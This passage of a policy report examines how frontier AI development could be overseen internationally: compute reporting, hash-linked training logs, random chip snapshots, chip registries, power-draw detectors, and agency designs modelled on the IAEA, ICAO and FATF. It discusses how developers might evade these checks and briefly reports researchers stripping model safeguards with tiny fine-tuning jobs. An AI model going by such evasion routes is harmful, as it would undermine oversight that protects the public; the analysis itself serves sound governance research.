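In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports. Many organisations said they used a mixture of measured tests and expert judgement, and deliberate attempts to make their models misbehave were common. Tools for marking AI-generated content were much less common and came mainly from some of the largest companies. The OECD compared what organisations had written about themselves and did not audit them, so its findings are better evidence of which practices companies want to be known for than of how well they carry them out.

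The public can read every OECD answer, whereas most of what the AI Office receives is confidential. Journalists, customers and former employees can therefore compare a company's claims with its behaviour. But publication also gives companies a reason to report only what they have already announced, and the OECD cannot demand the missing details. A developer that stopped reporting would owe no fine and could keep selling its models in every OECD country.

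## How a reported training log could be checked

The EU's AI Office relies on the compute figures that developers report and has no independent technical method of checking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that Britain, and the United States under its 2023 reporting rules, did not set up such a method either. An overseer that charged a levy would need one, because developers could save money by understating their compute.

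### What the log must contain

To calculate a levy on compute, an overseer needs to know only what chips the developer used, how long they ran and their average speed, both for the model itself and for any earlier model it was built on. This information reveals little about how the model works.

A log needs much more detail if an overseer is to use it to check safety claims. A developer might claim that it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data, and that the finished model didn't help people make them in tests. To check the first claim, the overseer needs access to the data. To check the second, it needs proof that the tested model is the one the developer released. The log therefore has to include the data, code, settings and saved versions of the model, and link each test result to a particular version.

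Developers can use hashes to link these records without handing them over. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A developer that submits the hash of the model it tested cannot later swap in another model without the overseer noticing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the overseer's work into four checks. The overseer must confirm that the declared training happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that there is no large group of undeclared chips. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a perfect method for one is of little use if another is missing.

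### Snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an overseer could check training without seeing the developer's secrets, and much of the later work builds on it. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses at random moments and copies that part to the developer's storage. The firmware also calculates a hash of the copy and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the overseer trusts. The developer cannot prepare for these snapshots because it does not know when they will happen.

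The overseer cannot tell from a snapshot alone which model the numbers came from, so the developer also has to supply a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training is nearly repeatable, so the same starting weights, data and settings should produce almost the same result. Repeating the training described in a genuine transcript will therefore produce weights that closely match the snapshot, which is unlikely if the transcript was invented.

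Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. The overseer instead picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training up to the later one. It accepts the result if:

distance between recomputed and reported weights < ε

Here, ε is a small allowance for hardware noise, which makes even honest repetitions drift apart.

Suppose the imagined run on 150,000 chips has 1,000 such stretches and the overseer repeats 10 of them. This takes 1% of the original computing and costs about $7.2 million. If the developer falsified 20% of the stretches, the overseer has an 89% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer falsified only 1%, the chance is about 10%.

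The repetition takes place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connections. The developer loads its data and weights there, and the overseer learns only whether they match the hashes and pass the tests. A cluster of 1,500 chips would need 100 days to repeat 1% of the imagined run, so unless the checks began during training, the results might come too late to stop the developer from finishing a dangerous model.

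### Inspecting a sample of chips

A dishonest developer could withhold the logs from the chips it used for a secret run. Inspectors would therefore choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

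The chance that inspectors miss a secret run is roughly:

(1 − share of chips in the run × chance that such a chip has a snapshot)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips they inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. Inspecting 24 chips then gives a better than 90% chance of finding the run. If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine 242.

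A snapshot from early in a run is not evidence of a violation, because the run may have stopped before it reached the compute threshold. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach at least twice the threshold. An overseer could compensate by setting this threshold at half the legal limit.

Shavit estimated that, if the world had 10 million chips, about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within a month of its end. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If Shavit's other assumptions held, that many chips would require roughly twice as many inspectors, which would still be a small organisation by international standards.

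### What the proposal assumes

Shavit assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need large training runs on specialised chips, and that the overseer knows who owns nearly all of those chips. The chips must also have firmware that nobody can replace without leaving traces. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

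His design also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this problem, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots, and his guarantee would cover only the chips a developer agreed to have monitored. This limit might be acceptable in a voluntary scheme but would be a serious gap in a levy, because developers would have a financial reason to train on the exempt chips.

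The largest unsolved problem is that a developer could submit a fake training transcript. Shavit adapted his test from "proof of learning", a method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original. The overseer in Shavit's scheme faces a stronger opponent than the original method did, because the developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more than the cost of the training run to disguise it.

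He suggests two defences. One is to require the developer to start every run from random weights produced by an agreed method. This would stop it from presenting one long run as several short ones, which would also help with the splitting loophole in the levy. The other is to have the developer file hashes of its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is difficult when a model learns by practising on tasks, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way.

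Three years later, Ansari still lists proof of training as plausible but without a working prototype. Researchers have built or specified parts of the system for easier cases. *OVIG* (2026) describes how an audit committee could replay additional training that a company buys from an outside provider. It allows for legitimate differences between hardware, but does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the stored values that guide each update to the model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed record of a model's data and settings, with hashes that reveal later changes. It works for simple models that sort images or make predictions from tables. This shows that software can generate such a record automatically, but not that the record would withstand a determined frontier developer.

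### Evidence from outside the transcript

An overseer could compare the transcript with evidence not written by the developer. The readiness ratings below mostly follow Ansari, who assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026.

| Evidence | Readiness in 2026 | Trade secrets it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | In use for billing | How much computing a customer buys, and when |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Needs research for large runs | Only agreed facts, if the hardware is secure |
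| Network monitoring | Design stage | Hashes at first; selected contents go to a sealed facility |
| Power use | Site meters ready; detailed sensors in laboratory tests | When chips work and on what kind of job |
| Chip registry | Possible within a few years | The size, location and growth of a developer's hardware |
| On-site inspection | Ready | Building layout, equipment and anything left in view |

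Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing the chips. However, a developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud company, and one that rents from several companies leaves only part of the record with each. An overseer would have to combine these records, and would want extra evidence whenever the cloud company and the developer had the same owner.

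Attestation means that a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. In principle, a chip could attest that it used certain data and performed a certain number of operations without revealing the data. NVIDIA's H100 chip already has some of the necessary features, but Ansari reports that its protected mode does not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier run would require. Ansari cites estimates that a tamper-resistant operation counter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years before enough chips had one.

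Security is also a problem. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the chip itself after selling it, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether hardware could ever support checks between rival states. Some expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

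Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid the need to replace the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that would hash all information entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would keep the original data, and the overseer could later demand selected pieces and check them in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly detect the run. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

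A site's electricity meter shows roughly how hard its chips are working, but a more detailed measurement may show what kind of work they are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. The detection software had recordings only of permitted work (an idle chip or one answering requests) and flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

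This is a promising result for a method that did not need examples of cheating, although Kimpson used a very small model and did not test an operator that adapted to the detector. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the overseer would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If they included training, the detector could miss later training without giving any sign that something was wrong.

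A chip registry would list each advanced chip and its owner from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible because few factories make the chips. A chip could also help prove its location by answering coded messages from several servers whose locations are known. No signal travels faster than light, so each response time limits how far the chip can be from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Rivals would learn from a registry how quickly a developer was expanding, but nothing about its models.

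On-site inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater physical access can often make up for technical methods that do not exist yet. Inspectors could count chips, examine original usage records and install meters, with managed access to protect sensitive areas, as in chemical inspections. Baker and colleagues would add interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These could also start soon, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and whether any will report it.

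An overseer that began work soon would have reasonable evidence for a levy. It could compare usage records with electricity bills and chip counts, and an error of a few per cent would change the levy by only a few per cent. However, it could not yet rely on a transcript to prove which data went into a frontier model.

### A chip-hour balance

The usage records allow a calculation much like the IAEA's material balance. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. A data centre with 100,000 chips therefore has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours. Suppose that the developer's records account for 66 million of them:

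| Use during the month | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 48 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 14 million |
| Idle or under repair | 4 million |
| Unaccounted for | 6 million |
| Total | 72 million |

If the chips average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing time could hold:

6,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 86% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 9% of the former American threshold of 10²⁶. It is also 86 times the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The missing time could therefore hide the training of a substantial model, though probably not one near the frontier.

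The result is sensitive to the assumed speed of 40% of the chips' maximum, the same as in the imagined run. If the developer's code reached 46%, the missing hours would be enough for 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. Even at 40%, a gap of the same size the next month would take the total past that threshold.

A gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since jobs crash and staff forget to record repairs. The missing time is equivalent to 8,333 chips working all month. In use, those chips would have drawn 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 12 megawatts in total, so the electricity records could show whether they were busy or idle.

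The 66 million hours also need checking, because a developer could overstate how long a legitimate job took and use the extra time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or chips that draw more power than their declared work requires. The overseer could repeat a short part of the job on similar chips to estimate how long the whole job should have taken.

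The records would have to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in this data centre. Ruling out 10²³ FLOP would require 99.9%, which ordinary crashes and repairs would make very difficult. A company with a million chips would need to account for more than 99% to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A small percentage error in a large AI company's records could hide a dangerous amount of computing, just as one at a large plutonium plant could hide a dangerous amount of plutonium.

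### What the checks would miss

The balance covers only chips that the overseer knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners, but could identify the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources to look for large, visible sites, so governments could probably find many more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

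Smugglers have already moved chips in comparable numbers. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which would be about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips to remain workable as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, which is a good reason to start a registry before many more chips are sold.

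Developers can also split training across several places, so that no single site looks large enough to matter. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Llama 3.1 is about 40 times as large, so this method had not reached the frontier, but it is improving. If every site is in the registry, the overseer can add up chip-hours across sites and companies. Distributed training is a much more serious problem if the sites are both small and undeclared.

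Training can resemble ordinary use even on a declared chip. Kimpson reviews two earlier detectors that identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy in normal tests. The detection rate of one fell to 43% against a kind of disguise its designers had not prepared for. Training is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use when a model learns by practising on tasks, because it then produces answers during training much as it does for customers.

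Even the most accurate compute record would not prove that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an overseer verified beyond doubt that a developer stayed below a limit, the limit might be the wrong one. A transcript can help establish what data a model learned from and which tests it passed, but not that the tests covered every dangerous ability. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove those properties to anyone else.

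A model can also change after the overseer has checked it. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened the safeguards of two language models with further training on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A chip-hour balance would not reveal such a small job. The overseer could require developers to report changes to the models they run themselves, and could then repeat its safety tests. But if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can change the model on an unregistered computer.

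## Proposals for an international AI agency

Someone needs the legal right to carry out checks on chips and training logs. A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, counts 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, and Belfield (2024) each worked out a design in some detail. Both designs would leave national governments to license and punish developers, and would use trade to pressure countries that refuse to take part. Belfield would deny those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues would shut the countries' AI products out of foreign markets and might withhold chips as well.

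### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield starts with national law, which would require notices, security measures and test results from developers. Companies that own data centres would have to report the largest centres and any big computing jobs for foreign customers.

He expects all these duties to become stricter over time. For security, he refers to a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached level three, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels are meant to keep out foreign intelligence services. Regulators might eventually block a model's release until the company had added safeguards or trained the model further.

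His International AI Agency would then make these national rules consistent. He thinks the agency could grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government testing centres that about ten countries and the EU agreed to link in 2024. The institutes would compare their methods, and governments would turn the best ones into shared standards at international summits.

The agency's first checks would be simple. If a developer had promised to reach a certain level of security before training a more dangerous model, the agency would look up the promise and ask independent testers whether the developer had kept it. Later, governments could let the agency monitor chips remotely and eventually send auditors into data centres. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

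Starting small makes it easier for governments to agree, but it puts the most useful checks last. Comparing published documents would not expose a developer that had understated its compute. Belfield accepts that the whole system may take years or decades to build.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would ban the export of advanced chips to uncertified countries. The agreement would begin with a chip registry, followed by records of each change of owner, random audits and security features on the chips. It would back up the agency's standards only in its last phase.

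Belfield thinks the agreement could work because so few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. A handful of governments could therefore enforce the agreement, but they would also decide which other countries got chips.

His plan also depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous data centres. He describes a possible run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made such sites unnecessary.

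### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other areas with their own laws), not developers or models. It would assess whether each jurisdiction had adopted the international standards and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them.

One proposed standard would have each country issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and another for the company itself, which would depend on its security and past compliance. The third would be for data centres with more than a set number of advanced chips, such as 1,000. Their owners would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

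These example thresholds are consistent with each other. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a data centre just below the chip threshold could not quickly train a model far above the training threshold. But that much computing would cost only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour, so many start-ups and some universities would need licences. Regulators would have far more applications to read than if they licensed only the five to ten largest companies.

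The developer would submit its plans before training, including the data, the training method and the hardware. Its own government would check that the run took place on that hardware, perhaps with Shavit's snapshots, so the developer's secrets would stay with a regulator in its own country. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage over international inspectors, who would probably learn secrets if they examined the most advanced companies closely enough to judge safety.

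The scheme leaves out systems that a state builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. Private companies also do most of the leading work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested an estimated $3 billion. However, a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous training run into a military programme. Other countries might then see only that a large number of registered chips had gone to its defence ministry.

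### How aviation and shipping agencies get results

Trager and colleagues modelled their design on organisations that have little power to punish. ICAO, the aviation agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. National regulators then decide how to respond. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can restrict that country's airlines. From May 2021 to September 2023, it barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States.

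ICAO also helps governments fix the problems its audits find. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. A small country that failed an AI audit would probably need similar help, since there are few experienced AI regulators.

The IMO also audits governments, and leaves port officials to detain ships that break its rules. Foreign authorities can physically turn away an aircraft or hold a ship in port, but a user in a certified country could download a model from an uncertified country within hours.

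At the Chicago conference that created ICAO, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, but the United States feared that this would hold back its aircraft industry. *Look to the Skies* says the delegates never really settled the economic dispute and left landing rights to deals between individual countries. They did agree on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The commentary recommends the same division for AI, with safety standards open to everyone and export controls left to smaller groups. Under that division, a levy would probably fall among the disputed economic questions, as fares did in Chicago.

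### What grey-listing does to a country

The third model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Officials from other governments review each country's laws and judge whether those laws achieve 11 outcomes in practice. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to put it on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. Countries on that list have to complete an agreed set of reforms. The FATF also keeps a stricter "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea, and calls on other governments to take protective measures against the countries on it.

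Banks that handle a grey-listed country's payments face more checks and a greater risk of fines, so some demand extra paperwork or leave, although grey-listing does not oblige anyone to stop doing business with the country. Kida and Paetzold's working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that foreign capital flowing into a listed country falls by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

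That figure is uncertain because countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records of international bank transfers and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent as many as before. This result and the earlier figure measure different things, but both suggest that being listed costs a country money.

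Governments work hard to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. Pakistan completed 34 reforms between June 2018 and October 2022, and South Africa completed 22 between February 2023 and October 2025. These cases are the best evidence that a body without a treaty or its own inspectors can change national laws. But the process is slow. South Africa was on the list for more than two and a half years, far longer than the hypothetical 100-day training run.

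The pressure on powerful countries is weaker. The Task Force has never grey-listed a G7 member. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but the following year it repeatedly rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

The mechanism may also be difficult to copy for AI. Banks can see which country a payment came from, but customs officers cannot tell whether a carmaker used a model from an uncertified country to design a gearbox, because the model leaves no mark on it. Trager and colleagues would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They compare this to certified timber, which inspectors trace from the forest to the shop, but AI would be harder to trace, and most large companies may soon use it somewhere in their work. The ban would be much easier to enforce if it covered only chips and direct access to models.

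### Who reports, inspects and pays

| | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers and data centres, to their own government | The same companies, to their own government, which then reports to the international body |
| Who inspects companies | National regulators at first, later the agency as well | National regulators, or the international body if a government asks it to |
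| Who pays | Member states, if the agency copied the IAEA | States pay for their own regulators, and a founding group invests in the body |
| What a refusing country loses | Imports of advanced chips | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly imports of chips |

The two designs are fairly similar, and Belfield describes the difference between monitoring countries and monitoring projects as a spectrum. They would differ most clearly if a government and its largest developer both wanted to hide a training run. Belfield's auditors might eventually enter the data centre, while the certification body could refuse to renew the country's certificate, but only if it first noticed that something was wrong.

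Neither design relies on a levy, but one could be added to either. Members could make collecting the levy a condition of certification, and each government would then bill its own developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. An international body with the same budget would need a levy of $45,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP if its members' developers used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The imagined run would owe about $23 million, or 3% of its computing cost.

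A government that failed to collect the levy would risk losing access to chips or markets. Because that access matters to it every year, this would be a stronger sanction than the IOPC Funds have against missing reports.

### What happens to a country that refuses

A country that refused Belfield's terms would keep the chips it already had. Suppose it owns the 150,000 chips from the imagined run, which performed 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the country would need 500 days to match the next year's largest run and 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to match the one after that. Denying it new chips would therefore soon leave it unable to compete at the frontier.

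Chip controls would do much less to stop a country from training models as capable as today's than to stop it from training frontier models. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, the country's chips could produce a model like today's largest in ten days. The controls would therefore be effective if only frontier models were dangerous, but not if today's models already were. The country could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, so exporters would have to check who was using their data centres as well as who owned them.

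Under the other design, a country with a large AI industry would lose customers, while one that trains models only for its own use would lose almost nothing. That is probably why Trager and colleagues suggest combining the import ban with controls on chip exports. They cite a 2022 review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with trade or financial provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.

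Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer that others impose them. Trager and colleagues propose making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid it.

The same rule could destroy the agreement if a large country left. If the United States withdrew, every other member, such as Germany, would have to choose between giving up American models and losing its own certificate. Many would probably keep the models, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. They think the agreement might survive in a weaker form, with each member free to decide which restrictions to apply.

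### Which jobs belong together

Ho and colleagues list eight jobs that international institutions could do for AI, none of which is raising money from developers. Four of the jobs concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building agreement about risks, developing advanced AI and giving more countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

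One proposal divides the work among four possible institutions. A commission of experts would assess the evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does. A governance organisation would handle all the work concerning rules. A partnership between governments and companies would develop AI and share it with countries that lack it. A separate project would bring researchers together to work on safety.

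Each job has its own difficulties, which is one reason to separate them. An expert commission has to avoid politics, which would be hard if its staff also decided who could buy chips. A safety project needs access to companies' models, and developers may be less open with researchers whose colleagues can punish them. A partnership that distributes powerful AI has to guard against misuse but also needs willing recipients.

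There is still a good argument for combining some of these functions. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that a share in the benefits of AI could persuade countries to accept oversight. Belfield would therefore put standards, monitoring and access in one agency. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the body they propose or another one should share the technology.

A country's access to AI could depend on its certificate without one organisation controlling both certification and access. The agency could publish its findings, and a separate fund could decide which countries to help. ICAO and the American aviation regulator already divide their work this way. The separation would also protect auditors from pressure to pass a country because their colleagues had promised it a data centre.

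An international AI agency's regulatory tasks may not all need the same members. According to Ho and colleagues' analysis, making national regulations consistent requires only common standards and help in applying them, while managing rivalry between states also requires monitoring and perhaps control of inputs to AI development. Almost every country could join a body that set common standards, but managing rivalry depends mainly on the United States and China. Combining the two tasks could therefore delay useful standards for years.

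### What governments proposed in late 2026

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report cited in the commentary *Look to the Skies*. Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details for later. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, the closest any of these proposals came to the reporting duties of an international overseer. None of the proposals that the commentary describes includes a levy or penalties for countries that refuse.

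More than 30 countries backed a joint declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They wanted to build on existing UN mechanisms and explore whether a new institution was needed, but did not agree to create one. Guterres went further in late November by appealing for independent oversight, though he did not propose a levy or penalties.

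Other declarations dealt with narrower subjects. In November, the United Arab Emirates signed one at the Paris Peace Forum on protecting children from untested AI models. On 16 November, it joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the signatories promised to protect sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains for AI. A chip agreement would have to protect these, among others, but the article mentions no inspections of the signatories' own developers.

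The United States and China, where the largest developers are based, have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, a more modest step than creating an agency. The two governments announced the channel after President Trump and President Xi met in September, and they planned another round of talks for November. Delo points out that neither government reliably receives the necessary information from its own companies. Neither US federal law nor September's White House accord requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to regulators.

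President Trump has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to develop ways of reporting break-ins and other incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million, a sixth of its British counterpart's. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

China's government has more legal power over its companies but divides it among several ministries and agencies. It has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to those models or to companies' internal records. Both countries would therefore need to make domestic changes before an international body could certify them, even if they wanted it to.

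### Would the United States and China take part?

Neither government has yet agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and the new Congress could not easily overrule him. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Congress also cannot join a treaty without the president.

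Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers are more divided over AI than they were over aviation or nuclear weapons, which they all wanted to keep from other countries. A leading country may suspect that its rivals want to use the monitoring system to learn its companies' secrets. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model altogether.

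Giving the leading states more influence over the agency might persuade them to join. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency could do the same for those most advanced in AI, with seats changing hands as other countries caught up. Requiring consensus would reassure the United States and China more, because either could block a rule it disliked, but the same veto could leave the agency with a compute threshold that was years out of date.

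Chip controls give an agency little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. China is more vulnerable but makes AI chips of its own. Other countries could put pressure on the United States, since American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines, but the American threats over the shipping levy suggest that few governments would risk it.

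The US government is willing to use export controls when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 it used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal talks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). 80,000 Hours expects both parties in Congress to support stronger controls on chip sales to China. The tools for Belfield's chip agreement are therefore popular in Washington, but the United States is not willing to accept the other half of the agreement, under which an international agency would judge it too.

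Another of Belfield's proposals could make Chinese participation harder still. He suggests that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models jointly with private companies, and seek agreements with their adversaries in the last phase. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier training to one company or one country. China might well conclude that it was being asked to accept limits on its chips while its rival built the most powerful models. The chip agreement would be more credible as a safety measure without this joint project.

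A smaller group of countries could begin without the United States or China, which Trager and colleagues expect may be necessary. This would let members test their standards and audits, and later members could join an existing system instead of negotiating a new one. But members that strictly enforced their import rules would have to give up American and Chinese models. The group would probably need to start with audits and reporting, and add trade restrictions only when more large markets had joined.

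### Influence from the companies

An agency would need people who understand frontier training, and most of them work for a few companies. Trager and colleagues warn that companies may gain control of the bodies that set their standards. In a certification scheme, this could happen both when experts write the international standards and when a national regulator applies them. International inspectors might never examine a developer that had won over its own regulator.

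People from industry also helped design these proposals. Two of the 12 people who wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* worked for Microsoft, and several of Ho's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Someone without a commercial interest should therefore look closely at the choice to keep international inspectors away from frontier developers, although these ties don't make the arguments wrong and the certification plan would impose real duties on those companies.

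Many in the industry want some kind of international standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has backed a global standards body, and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support international work on slowing automated AI development. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer a single set of rules, even a weak one, because meeting different requirements in every country is expensive.

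Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has instead proposed an American body modelled on FINRA, through which US stockbrokers regulate their own industry. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could hire experts quickly, but an international agency that accepted its certificates would rely on an organisation close to the companies it supervised.

One protection is to give other groups voting power. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes. An AI body could set its standards in a similar way. Independent audits would also help, provided developers did not choose and pay their own auditors. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify, report and independently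 audit.

### The cost to poorer countries

Both designs could shut out countries that have done nothing dangerous. A government with no AI industry might fail certification only because it had no AI regulator, and its hospitals and universities could then lose access to advanced chips. Grey-listing has shown how expensive such a label can be for a country with few resources to get it removed.

Trager and colleagues would let the international body monitor companies on behalf of any government that asked. The government would still have to punish violations, but it would not need to hire its own specialists or build secure computer systems. Sharing staff in this way seems sensible, especially since many countries would have only one or two data centres to inspect. The body could also exempt countries with no data centre above the threshold from most of the requirements, much as the OPCW asks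 little of states with no relevant chemical industry.

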